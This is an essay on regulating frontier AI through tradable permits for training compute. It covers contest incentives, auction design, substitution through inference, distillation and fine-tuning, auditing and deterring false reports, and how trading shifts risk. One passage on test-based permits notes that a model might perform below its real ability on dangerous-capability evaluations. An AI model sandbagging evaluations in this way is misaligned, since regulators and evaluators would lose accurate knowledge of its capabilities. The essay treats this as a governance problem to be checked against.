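Gan inferred the strength of the contest rather than measuring it, by assuming that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research and calculating how much the prize must depend on speed for them to do so. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project's example. The model also leaves out revenue from customers during the race and treats the danger as over once AI outperforms the experts.

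The contest's share of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule also depends on the order of the calculation. It is 91% if Gan removes the contest first, but only 39% if Gan first makes each laboratory count the whole hazard it creates. The average is 65%, which falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. In that case, a month's delay at the racing pace reduces *H* by only 0.017.

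If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and the shared hazard are enough to explain the pace in the model, without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5–10%. Developers who believe such figures may be racing partly because they see little danger, and would bid high for permits partly for the same reason.

### Auctions, holding limits and use-it-or-lose-it rules

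Auctions deal with some of these problems. A developer that starts with no permits cannot profit by withholding them. Large buyers also have less power than large sellers when firms can save permits for later, because the other firms know that the buyer will be back and hold on to their permits until it pays more. In one of Montero's examples, a large firm raises total costs by 28% if it starts with all the saved permits, but by 7% if it starts with none.

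In an ordinary auction where everyone pays the same price, a large buyer can keep the price down by bidding for fewer permits than it wants, or stay away and buy from smaller firms afterwards. Montero proposes refunding part of what each firm pays, so that its final bill equals the cost it imposes on the others. In the example, Cedar would win 37 permits at $18 million each, or $666 million in all. Alder and Birch would have to make cuts costing them $243 million, all of which they would have avoided if Cedar had not taken part, so Cedar pays that amount and gets the rest back. Because Cedar's bill depends on the other firms' bids, it gains nothing by misstating what the permits are worth to it.

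Montero tested the idea in a simulation of five polluters on Chile's Bío-Bío River. Abatement cost $3.8 million a year under the auction, compared with $11.7 million under a uniform standard. So a market with as few participants as frontier AI can work well if its rules are good. But the refunds would cut the government's revenue in the three-developer example from $1,620 million to $540 million. They also encourage developers only to bid what permits are worth to them, which still includes the value of beating a rival.

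A holding limit would tackle hoarding more directly. If nobody could hold more than 40 permits, Cedar could buy the 37 it needed but not the 46 it held when hoarding. The limit would have to cover whole corporate groups, or a developer could hoard through subsidiaries. The regulator would also need to know roughly how many permits each developer needed, since too low a limit would block useful trades.

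A use-it-or-lose-it rule, which takes unused permits away from their holder, suits AI less well. Cedar could keep its 10 spare permits by training a model it had no use for. Its rivals would be no better off, and total training would rise again from 80 units to 90. Requiring developers to offer spare permits at the market price before they expire would help rivals without rewarding pointless training, though the rivals would use some of the permits. A government that cared only about reducing total training would do better to let the hoarded permits expire.

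## Whether a unit of compute stands for a unit of risk

A permit market in training compute can fail even if auditors ensure that developers report their compute correctly, because two models trained with the same compute may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. The sulphur market had less of this problem, since each permit covered a ton of the pollutant itself. Compute is only one input to a model, and how much harm follows from it depends on what the model can do, who can use it and how well its safeguards work.

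### Why regulators chose compute

General-purpose language models trained with more compute have usually been more capable. As developers add compute and data, a model's errors in predicting text shrink along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law, so developers can roughly forecast how good a model will be before they pay to train it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, gives this as one reason to regulate by compute. A regulator can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test capabilities only once there is a model.

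But they recommend using compute as a filter to identify models worth testing, not as a measure of risk. Charging for permits on every unit of compute requires a stronger assumption, that each unit adds about the same risk.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measured how closely scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, follow compute across 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all models and 45% across those from ten major developers. At the frontier, it accounted for 80–90% of performance. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50% to 69%.

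Individual models vary much more. Even among models from the same developer, and after allowing for release dates, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If the less efficient model scored 50%, the more efficient one would score about 78% with the same compute, and both would need the same number of permits. On a test of difficult mathematics, the difference was 186-fold.

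These figures mostly describe an earlier way of building models. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from parameters and tokens alone. Their data end when reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were still new. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, also found that better models had used more compute, but the trend excluded many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, because they lacked compute estimates.

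In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that rules based on pre-training would become less effective as developers turned to reasoning. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For a while, developers did get most of their gains from other sources. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built its flagship models on a single pre-trained model, GPT-4o, for 18 months. Gains from pre-training then recovered, and OpenAI's results improved steeply in 2026. More compute still increases capability, but the size of the increase has changed too much in three years for one permit to represent a steady amount of risk.

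### How a permit price changes what developers do

All this evidence comes from a time when developers had no reason to economize on permits. Suppose the chips for one unit of training compute cost $10 million to rent, and another method would give the same gain in capability for $20 million. Without permits, a developer chooses the compute. A permit that costs $18 million raises the total for the compute to $28 million, so the developer switches to the other method. The regulator records one unit of abatement, but the model is just as capable as it would have been with the extra compute.

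This moves risk from one method to another. If developers cut 30 units of training and recover 80% of the lost capability in other ways, about 80% of the expected fall in risk may disappear. Neither a border charge nor a worldwide cap would prevent this, because nothing has moved across a border.

### Compute spent when people use the model

Inference compute is the easiest substitute for training compute, because a training permit would not cover it. A model usually does better if it reasons for longer, or tries a problem many times and keeps the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the EU's compute threshold does not count this compute.

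Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, estimates from OpenAI's results that matching the gain from 100 times more inference typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. If the same relation holds at smaller scales, a developer could avoid a hundredfold increase in that training by using ten times as much compute on each answer. Epoch AI replies that there is little data on reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast. That fall would make it even easier to replace training with inference.

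The extra inference adds to the cost of every answer. That is expensive for a chatbot with millions of users but affordable for a few valuable tasks, such as searching a bank's software for flaws. This switch could therefore be cheapest for developers in some of the work that regulators worry about most.

A regulator could try to count both kinds of compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests estimating capability with a weighted sum of logarithms:

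capability ≈ a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

Here *a* and *b* are the weights. If they are equal, a developer can make up for halving its training compute by doubling its inference compute, whether the halving saves 50 permits or one. The regulator therefore could not set a single exchange rate between training and inference compute. The burden of inference permits would also fall mainly on ordinary customers.

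### Reinforcement learning and experiments

A permit scheme can count reinforcement learning, since it is part of training, but a unit of compute used for it may add far more capability than a unit used for pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to refine. With newer reasoning methods, the developer gets equal performance from $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of refinement. If permits were proportional to spending, the developer would need about a ninth as many.

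Under a cap, developers would shift towards reinforcement learning until it lost this advantage, which may not take long. Epoch AI expected that developers would soon be using so much compute for it that tripling that amount would be like tripling all training compute. This form of displacement is probably the least worrying, because the permits cover reinforcement learning and its advantage shrinks as developers use it more.

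If permits cover only the final training run, which produces the released model, they leave a larger gap by omitting the compute used for experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Experiments leave chips idle more often, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of computing operations than of spending.

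Developers would respond to such a permit by running more experiments to find a training method that needs less compute in the final run. Companies with little compute already do this. Epoch AI says they are more willing to gamble on algorithms that could save a lot of compute, while richer rivals tend to keep to methods they trust. Requiring permits for all research compute would close this loophole, but it would also charge developers for safety research and for experiments that never lead to a model.

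### Starting from somebody else's model

A developer can save more compute by building on an existing model than by improving its own methods. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If a freely downloadable model took 50 units to train, a company could adapt it with less than half a permit.

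Distillation can save even more compute relative to the capability it delivers, because the student model gains from training that another developer has already done. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. Distillation accounts for only part of that difference, which covers every form of following, including theft and using methods that American companies have already proved.

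*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) excludes distilled models from its data because they could distort the relation between compute and capability. A regulator could not exclude these models, and a permit price would encourage developers to make more of them.

There is no obvious way to count the teacher's compute. Suppose a teacher model took 50 units to train and ten students each use one unit to learn from it. If each student needs only one permit, the scheme leaves out most of the compute that made the students capable. If each student also needs 50 permits for the teacher, developers must surrender 560 permits (50 for the teacher and 51 for each student) for 60 units of actual compute. The regulator could divide the teacher's 50 units among the students, but when a developer applies to train the first one, nobody knows how many will follow.

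### Small specialised models

Some harmful models need so little compute that a permit price would hardly affect them. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for several harmful campaigns with that needed for ordinary work, including call transcription, spam detection and protein-structure prediction. Current limits leave enough compute for the campaigns, and limits low enough to prevent them would disrupt much of the ordinary work.

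President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In a permit scheme, that would be like giving biological models a risk weight of 1,000. A model that used 0.01 units of compute would then need 10 permits instead of 0.01. But the weight would be the same for a model that designs vaccines and one that could help to design a virus, unless evaluators set a weight for each model.

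Permits could also make specialised models more attractive. A company that wants a biology tool might train a small model on biological data instead of paying for a large general one. The small model would lack many of the general model's abilities, but it might be just as dangerous in biology, and its developer might have no safety team.

### Permits for general capability

A permit for capability would cover all these methods, because developers would pay for the result however they achieved it. The regulator would first need a capability score that works across companies.

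In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI measures it on its own code, and Pachocki links the scores to the abilities that appeared at each level.

| Log-perplexity | Model | New ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
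| About 0.76 | A later model | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | Future models | Unknown |

Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it improves when a developer finds a better pre-training algorithm, even if the number of operations stays the same. But it misses gains from reasoning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they came out almost three years apart. Scores are also hard to compare across developers, who use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base, which scored 0.819, with OpenAI's models only because it had OpenAI's test data and used the same tokens.

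OpenAI proposes common limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor models better. It does not propose selling shares of a total, and it is hard to see what the total would be, because two models that each score 0.8 are not equivalent to one model with any particular score.

### Permits for expected harm

Expected harm is a better candidate for a permit unit, since regulators can at least add up dollars or deaths. Developers' own danger thresholds would not work as a unit because developers define them differently. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found that Google DeepMind defines its cyberattack threshold by the extra harm a model would cause, while OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its threshold policy in February 2026.

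To make the thresholds comparable, they calculate the harm from each type of attack with and without AI:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The difference is the harm that AI adds, which is then multiplied by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a service open to the public, less for one limited to trusted users, and possibly more for a model that anyone can download, since users can copy it and remove its safeguards.

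Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks a year, of which 5% succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 8%, the expected harm rises by $140 million to $240 million. If one permit covers $10 million of added harm, the developer needs 14 permits. If the number required is multiplied by 3 for models that anyone can download, a developer releasing the model that way needs 42.

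This is the closest thing to a unit of dangerous capability so far, but the inputs are weak. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the harm in the example were equally uncertain, the developer might need from 3 to 28 permits. They describe their settings as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. For AI that automates AI research, they test whether a model breaks the existing trend in progress instead of estimating harm. The result can trigger a rule but can't be used to calculate how many permits the model needs.

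Better tests might narrow these ranges, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Fast progress would also make a unit based on capability harder to use. If permits covered the length of task a model can complete, and that length doubled three times in a year, a frontier model at the end of the year would need eight times as many permits as one at the start.

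### Why capability does not behave like pollution

A small improvement in skill can cause a large increase in danger. Anterola and colleagues treat many attacks as chains in which every step must succeed. In a five-step chain, a model that raises the chance of success at each step from 50% to 80% raises the chance of completing the attack from 3% to 33%. A developer that had bought permits for a slightly better model could finish training and find that it needed ten times as many. With only a few other companies holding permits, it might be unable to buy the extra permits at any price.

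Models can also be dangerous in combination. If one model can do the first three steps of a five-step attack and another can do the last two, each may look harmless in its own evaluation, but an attacker with access to both could complete the attack.

Copying is a more basic problem. A power plant has to burn more coal to emit more sulphur, but anyone who has a model's files can copy them at almost no cost. Even without the files, rivals tend to catch up quickly. Epoch AI expects any capability that appears at the frontier to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year.

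If every copy needed permits, the regulator would have to collect them from everyone who downloaded the model. If only the original developer needed them, it would owe permits every year for a model it could no longer withdraw. If the developer went bankrupt, nobody would surrender permits, but the model would still be in use.

The number of dangerous models may not matter much either. Suppose ten developers each release a model that gives a weapon-maker the same help. Cutting the number from ten to five would achieve almost nothing, because the weapon-maker needs only one. Removing the danger would take a ban on all such models.

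For accidents during training, however, halving the number of runs can roughly halve the risk, as halving the tons of a pollutant might. If each of ten training runs has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%, and with five runs it is 4.9%. Permits are therefore better suited to the danger of losing control of a model during development than to the danger that people will misuse a released one.

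### When an imperfect price is better than none

Supporters of permits can accept most of these objections and still prefer a rough price on compute to none, as Christoph argues. A good reason for this preference comes from Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want a limit on compute instead of a market. They point out that capability evaluations find only the failures somebody thought to test for. A price on compute discourages larger models whether or not anyone has identified what is dangerous about them.

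Researchers disagree about how far to trust compute even as a threshold. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some support well-designed thresholds, some reject them, and others want to combine compute with measures closer to the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends against using compute alone, partly because it does not reflect how widely people use a model.

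Whether a rough price helps depends on what developers do instead. Let *s* be the share of the lost capability that they recover by other methods, and *k* the risk of that capability compared with the same capability from ordinary training. Then:

share of the expected risk reduction that remains = 1 − s × k

If developers recover 60% of the lost capability and it is no riskier than before, 40% of the benefit remains, which could justify the scheme if it is cheap to run. But if they recover the same 60% by adapting downloaded models without safeguards, and that capability is twice as risky, the benefit is −20%, meaning total risk is higher than without permits.

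Nobody has measured *s* or *k*. Both are probably lowest for the largest general-purpose training runs, where compute has explained most of the differences in performance and no stronger model exists to copy. They may rise as developers find other methods, so a compute price would be most useful in its first few years.

Instead of pricing compute, a government could use it as Pistillo and colleagues recommend, to decide which models to test, and base any further limits on the results. Only developers just above the testing threshold would then have a reason to economise on compute, whereas a permit scheme would give every developer that reason for every unit it used. The filter would therefore cause less displacement between methods, but it would not limit total training.

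## Counting compute, auditing developers and deterring false reports

Developers can save money on permits by under-reporting their compute, so a regulator needs a rule for what counts as training, a way to check reports and a penalty large enough to make false reporting unprofitable on average.

### Operations or chip-hours

A regulator can count compute from the model or from the chips. Counting from the model uses the rule of thumb in the first section, 6 × parameters × tokens. Counting from the chips uses a different formula:

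training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this formula to a language model trained for 370,000 H100-hours. With a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and a utilisation of 50%, the total is about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Auditors can check the hours against invoices and logs, but the 50% is an assumption. If utilisation was 40%, the total would be a fifth lower.

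The two methods can disagree even if everyone is honest. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of them raises the work from about six operations per parameter per token to about eight. The guidelines leave out this repeated work, but a count from the chips may include it. The guidelines also count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so an auditor who assumed the wrong format could be off by a factor of two.

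Comparing the two counts is a useful way to verify a report, and is among those listed in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service. If a developer reports 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP from its parameters and tokens but rented enough chips for twice that, it has to explain what it used the rest for.

The 30% margin of error described earlier applies whichever method a developer uses. In August 2026, the Commission still listed the July 2025 guidelines as current. None of the AI Act amendments from that summer listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) changes how developers count compute.

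### What counts as training

Under the guidelines, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with several exceptions. These rules help determine whether a single model exceeds a legal threshold. In a permit market, each exception would save developers money, because they would not need permits for the excluded compute.

| Use of compute | European rule | Difficulty for a permit market |
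|---|---|---|
| Making private synthetic data | Count it, including discarded samples | Hard to separate from other work |
| Making public synthetic data | Leave it out | Developers could publish data to avoid permits |
| Experiments that only teach staff lessons | Leave them out | Developers could call a real run an experiment |
| Training models that are later merged | Count all of them | Someone may already have surrendered permits |
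| Training the teacher model in distillation | Leave it out | Students gain capability without permits |
| Evaluations and safety tests | Leave them out | Developers could relabel other work as testing |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. But a developer may generate a large dataset and use parts of it in several models, which makes each model's share of that compute hard to calculate.

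Failed runs matter more. Suppose a developer trains five models with 8 units each, releases the best and calls the other four failures. If those four taught its staff something but contributed nothing else to the released model, the European approach would count 8 units instead of 40. That is reasonable for judging the released model but less so for capping total training, especially if the danger includes accidents during training, which a discarded model could also cause. A permit scheme would do better to require permits for every training run, whether or not it succeeds.

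A company that splits a training run between data centres can easily add up the compute used at each site. Compute is harder to count when the run is split between companies. If one company trains a model with 20 units of compute and another continues with 10, the finished model has used 30. The second company should surrender only 10 permits, provided that the first has already surrendered 20. The regulator would need a register linking each model to the permits surrendered for it. Otherwise it might require permits twice for the same compute, or each company might claim that the other had surrendered them.

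### Honest mistakes and systematic under-reporting

Random errors in developers' compute estimates partly cancel out when the estimates are added together. Suppose three developers use equal amounts of compute, and each one's estimate is typically 15% too high or too low, independently of the others. The typical error in the total is then 15% ÷ √3, or about 9%. With 100 developers of equal size, it would be 1.5%. Frontier AI has few developers, so errors would cancel less than in a pollution market with many firms.

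If harm is proportional to total compute, the remaining error does little damage, because years slightly below the cap offset years slightly above it. With a danger line, a single underestimate can matter. A developer that reported 50 units, but whose estimate was 15% too low, would have used almost 59 and could have crossed the line unnoticed.

Under-reporting does not cancel out, however many developers there are. If they all report only 80% of the compute they use, a cap of 90 units allows 90 ÷ 0.8 = 112.5 units of training. Alder, Birch and Cedar together then need to cut 7.5 units instead of 30, and the permit price falls from $18 million to about $5.6 million. Officials might take the low price as evidence that cutting compute is cheap.

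A regulator that knew developers were reporting only 80% of their compute could issue 72 permits and bring the real total back to 90. But if only Cedar under-reported, a lower cap would make its honest rivals pay for its cheating. Cedar could also avoid detection quite easily, without hiding any chips. If it reported 32% utilisation when the true figure was 40%, its compute would appear 20% lower. On 37 units of real use, that would save it $133 million at the original permit price.

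The European margin would allow an even larger gap. Developers that reported 90 units could have used 117, which is 30% more. The guidelines require a developer's best judgement, so deliberately underreporting within the margin would break them, but an investigator would struggle to prove intent. A permit scheme could instead require developers to hold permits for the top of the plausible range. A developer that measured its utilisation more precisely would then need fewer permits.

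### Charging for capacity instead

A regulator that did not trust reports of utilisation could require permits for capacity, as if every chip always ran at full speed. Santiago, Chile, did something similar with about 600 sources of airborne particles, including boilers and ovens. Inspectors could not tell how many hours each source ran, so its owner needed permits for the most it could emit in a year.

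*Pollution Markets with Imperfectly Observed Emissions* (Montero, 2005) shows that trading permits can increase pollution when emissions are imperfectly observed. Suppose two AI developers each have permits for 50 chips. One runs its chips 40% of the time and the other 90%, so together they do as much work as 65 chips running constantly. If the first sells 20 chips and their permits to the second, that total rises to 75, even though the number of permitted chips is still 100.

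In Montero's model, permits never cost firms more than a uniform standard, but they can lead to higher emissions when the firms that produce most also have the highest cleanup costs, because smaller producers then do most of the cleaning. Emissions can also be higher when cleaning up leads a firm to produce less, because dirtier firms then account for a larger share of output. Permits gave society a third more net benefit than standards in one numerical example and 8% less in another. Adding a minimum standard that every firm must meet improved on permits alone in some cases but made no difference in many others.

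Charging for capacity also removes some of the incentive to cut emissions. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports that plants in Santiago got no credit for running filters or changing fuels, although most reductions in particles come from treating the smoke after combustion. The market eventually closed after many plants switched to natural gas. Under a capacity charge for AI, a developer that used its chips to serve customers would need as many permits as one that used the same number of chips to train models day and night.

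### What makes honesty pay

A developer that hides a unit saves the price of a permit and pays a penalty only if the regulator finds out. If it cares only about money, it will report honestly when:

chance of detection × penalty per hidden unit ≥ permit price

If a permit costs $18 million and a developer has a 10% chance of facing an audit that always detects underreporting, the penalty has to be at least $180 million per unreported unit to deter it. If audits find only half of what developers hide, the chance of detection falls to 5% and the penalty has to be at least $360 million. The penalty should also rise with the permit price, or cheating will become profitable when permits are scarce.

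A ceiling on fines would weaken deterrence. For a company with turnover of $30 billion, the European maximum of 3% is $900 million. At a fine of $180 million per unit, a developer would reach the maximum after hiding five units and could hide another fifty without risking a larger fine.

More time to investigate would help, because former employees may talk years later. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that draft EU rules would restart the five-year limit on fines after certain investigative steps, up to a total of ten years. A fine imposed after five years can still deter a company that expects to be in business by then, but it can't undo any harm the model has caused in the meantime.

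### When the prize is market leadership

Suppose 10 extra units of training would raise a developer's chance of winning a $100 billion market by 10 percentage points, a gain worth $10 billion. If the developer can buy 10 permits for $180 million, cheating saves it only that amount, and the ordinary penalty is enough to deter it. The size of the market still affects the incentive to cheat, because other developers want to win it too and will bid up the price of permits.

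If the developer cannot buy permits at all, because rivals refuse to sell or because it has reached a ceiling, cheating is worth the full $10 billion. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to be $100 billion to deter cheating, which is twice what the hypothetical company in the first section is worth.

Confiscating the model would help deter cheating, because a developer that cheats would then keep the gain only if it escaped detection. The table shows the fine needed on top of confiscation.

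| Chance of detection | Fine alone | Fine if the cheat also loses the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 billion | $90 billion |
| 50% | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 90% | $11.1 billion | $1.1 billion |

Confiscation is of little use unless detection is likely. It also has to happen before the developer uses the model to win customers or design a better one. When the gain from cheating is this large, a government would probably deter more cheating by spending on monitoring than by raising fines. It could also threaten managers with prison sentences, which a company cannot serve for them.

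### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, who risk losing the client if they report bad news. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher.

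The researchers changed the auditors' incentives at a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to see the true figures.

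The White House accord asks AI companies to hire their own auditors, which repeats the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. An auditor of frontier developers would have only a handful of possible clients, so losing one would hurt it more than losing a client hurt an auditor in Gujarat. A permit scheme could easily pay for independent auditors, since 1% of the auction revenue in the three-developer example would be about $16 million a year. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because few people can audit a large training run and developers would worry about an auditor who had just visited a rival.

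### The Surat experiment

The best experimental evidence on permit markets later came from Gujarat. Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to create a market in particle emissions around Surat, a city of about 7 million people. All 318 plants in the experiment, most of them textile factories burning coal, had to install instruments that measured emissions continuously. The researchers randomly assigned 162 plants to the market and left 156 under the old rules, which limited the concentration of particles in the smoke.

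The market ran for ten periods of four to six weeks between September 2019 and April 2021, with a long break during the pandemic. Each permit covered one kilogram of particles. The regulator gave away 80% of permits and auctioned the rest, kept the price between 5 and 100 rupees, and limited how many permits a plant could hold. Plants could not save permits for later.

Three rules encouraged honesty:

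- **A deposit.** Each plant paid in advance, 200,000 rupees in most cases, and the regulator took fines from this money.
- **A fixed fine.** A plant short of permits owed 200 rupees a kilogram, twice the maximum permit price and at least 12 times the actual market price.
- **A charge for missing data.** If an instrument stopped reporting, the regulator assumed high emissions, and the assumption became harsher as more data went missing.

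In the first period, two plants did not have enough permits. One had also failed to pay its deposit, so the regulator closed it for two weeks. That plant paid a fine of 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost.

After that, plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time, whereas only 66% of the same plants had met the old standard before the experiment. The 99% includes one period in which the regulator gave out extra permits because the missing-data rule had charged plants that were closed after the lockdown. Without those permits, compliance would have been 97%.

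Plants in the market emitted 20–30% less than those under the old rules, partly because enforcement was better and the cap turned out to be stricter than the old standard. The regulator also tightened the cap from 280 tons a month to 170 once permits proved cheap.

Greenstone and colleagues used 8,433 permit bids to estimate each plant's cost of cutting emissions. They found that, at the same total emissions, the market lowered running costs for pollution control by 11% compared with the old rules. Even with emissions 30% lower, plants in the market would have spent 6% less than under the old rules. The researchers estimate that the health benefits of expanding the market would be at least 25 times the costs, which include about $5,000 a year to monitor each plant. Gujarat is now setting up a second market in Ahmedabad, according to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*.

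The most useful finding for AI may come from an earlier trial, in which installing the instruments alone did not affect emissions. Under the old rules, the regulator could not use their readings to punish anyone. Requiring AI developers to report their compute will probably achieve just as little if the reports have no consequences.

The missing-data rule would also work well for AI compute. If a cluster of 16,000 H100 chips stopped reporting for a day, the regulator could charge the developer for every operation the cluster might have performed at peak speed, about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is roughly 2.5 times what the cluster would perform at the speed assumed earlier, so the developer would have a good reason to keep the meter working.

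But the textile factories were not competing to lead a new industry, and an extra permit gave a plant only a few rupees' worth of flexibility. Surat also metered the pollutant itself, while AI training has no equally well-tested meter.

### What inspectors can check today

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how inspectors could build one for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Inspectors have two separate tasks, to check that developers describe their declared work accurately and to check that nobody is doing undeclared work, whether in a known data centre or in a hidden one filled with smuggled chips. The table lists six ways to do this.

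| Method | How it would work | Main weakness | Ready for use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own work | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and old chips may need replacing | Partly built, not yet secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | No |
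| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare declared work with the total the readings imply | Developers might fake work that passes the check | No |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal | Yes |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Some people lie well | Yes |
| Intelligence agencies | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Evidence is hard to share | Yes |

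In a compute audit using the sensor method, the developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals during training, along with the data used between them. An inspector would pick several intervals at random, repeat the training for each on a trusted computer and check that the result matches the next saved copy. If enough of them match, the inspector can accept the developer's compute count for the run. Power readings give an estimate of the data centre's total computation, and a large unexplained gap between that estimate and the reported total suggests hidden training.

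Researchers do not yet have reliable tests for code and data that a developer has designed to fool the inspector. They also need better ways to predict how efficiently a training run should use its chips and how much power it should draw. Without better predictions, a developer could still report 32% utilisation when the true figure was 40%.

### Checking companies and checking countries

A government can check its own companies without waiting for this technology. It can demand chip invoices, cloud bills and electricity records, and question employees under oath. Erben and colleagues add that cloud providers could confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing its model. Estimates from these methods would probably still be off by several per cent or more, but a domestic permit market could work despite that if it charged developers for the top of the estimated range.

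The European Union has started to use such powers, though for its thresholds rather than a cap. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and has launched a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Checking another country is much harder, because its government may be helping to hide the training. It could silence whistleblowers, coach employees before interviews or tamper with the chips. It might also refuse inspections for fear that foreign inspectors would steal its models. Any device used to monitor training would have to convince both sides that it measures accurately and reveals nothing else.

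Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every obstacle they identified, and think countries could eventually have six largely independent ways of catching a violation. But they expect people could evade the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. Until then, an international agreement would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and spies. They recommend pilot projects and contests in which experts try to defeat the devices.

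Those sources are better at revealing a secret data centre than a 20% error in reported utilisation. Countries could therefore enforce a ban on very large training runs sooner than a permit market, which needs an accurate count of every unit of compute. An agreement could begin with the ban and add trading once meters can provide that count.

### When the permit depends on a test

Risk weights and permits for capability would make another kind of false report possible. A developer would need fewer permits if its model did badly in tests of dangerous capabilities, so it might submit an unfinished version or give the model too little time to answer. The model might also perform below its real ability even if the developer didn't intend it to. In either case, an auditor who counted every chip correctly could still require too few permits because the test results were too low.

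Evaluators can reduce this problem by testing the model in several ways, training it briefly on the task, and comparing its score with those of models that used similar compute. They can also retest it after release and charge the developer for any difference. None of these checks guarantees that a low score is genuine, so a regulator could treat a low score like a missing reading in Surat and charge the full risk weight until the developer provides good evidence for a lower one.

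## Whether trading keeps total risk constant

If every developer reports honestly, trading keeps total compute at the cap. It keeps total risk constant only if a unit of compute is equally risky whoever uses it. If the buyers are more dangerous than the sellers, trading increases total risk even when everyone follows the rules.

### How trading can raise risk under a fixed cap

Equal cuts left Alder, Birch and Cedar with 30 units of compute each. After trading they used 22, 31 and 37 units, the same total of 90. If each unit of compute carries one unit of risk at Alder and Birch but four at Cedar, perhaps because Cedar has weaker safeguards, total risk is 240 units with no cap and 180 with equal cuts. Trading raises it to 22 + 31 + (4 × 37) = 201, which undoes about a third of the reduction from equal cuts.

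The change depends only on the permits that change hands:

change in total risk = sum of (permits each developer buys × its risk per unit)

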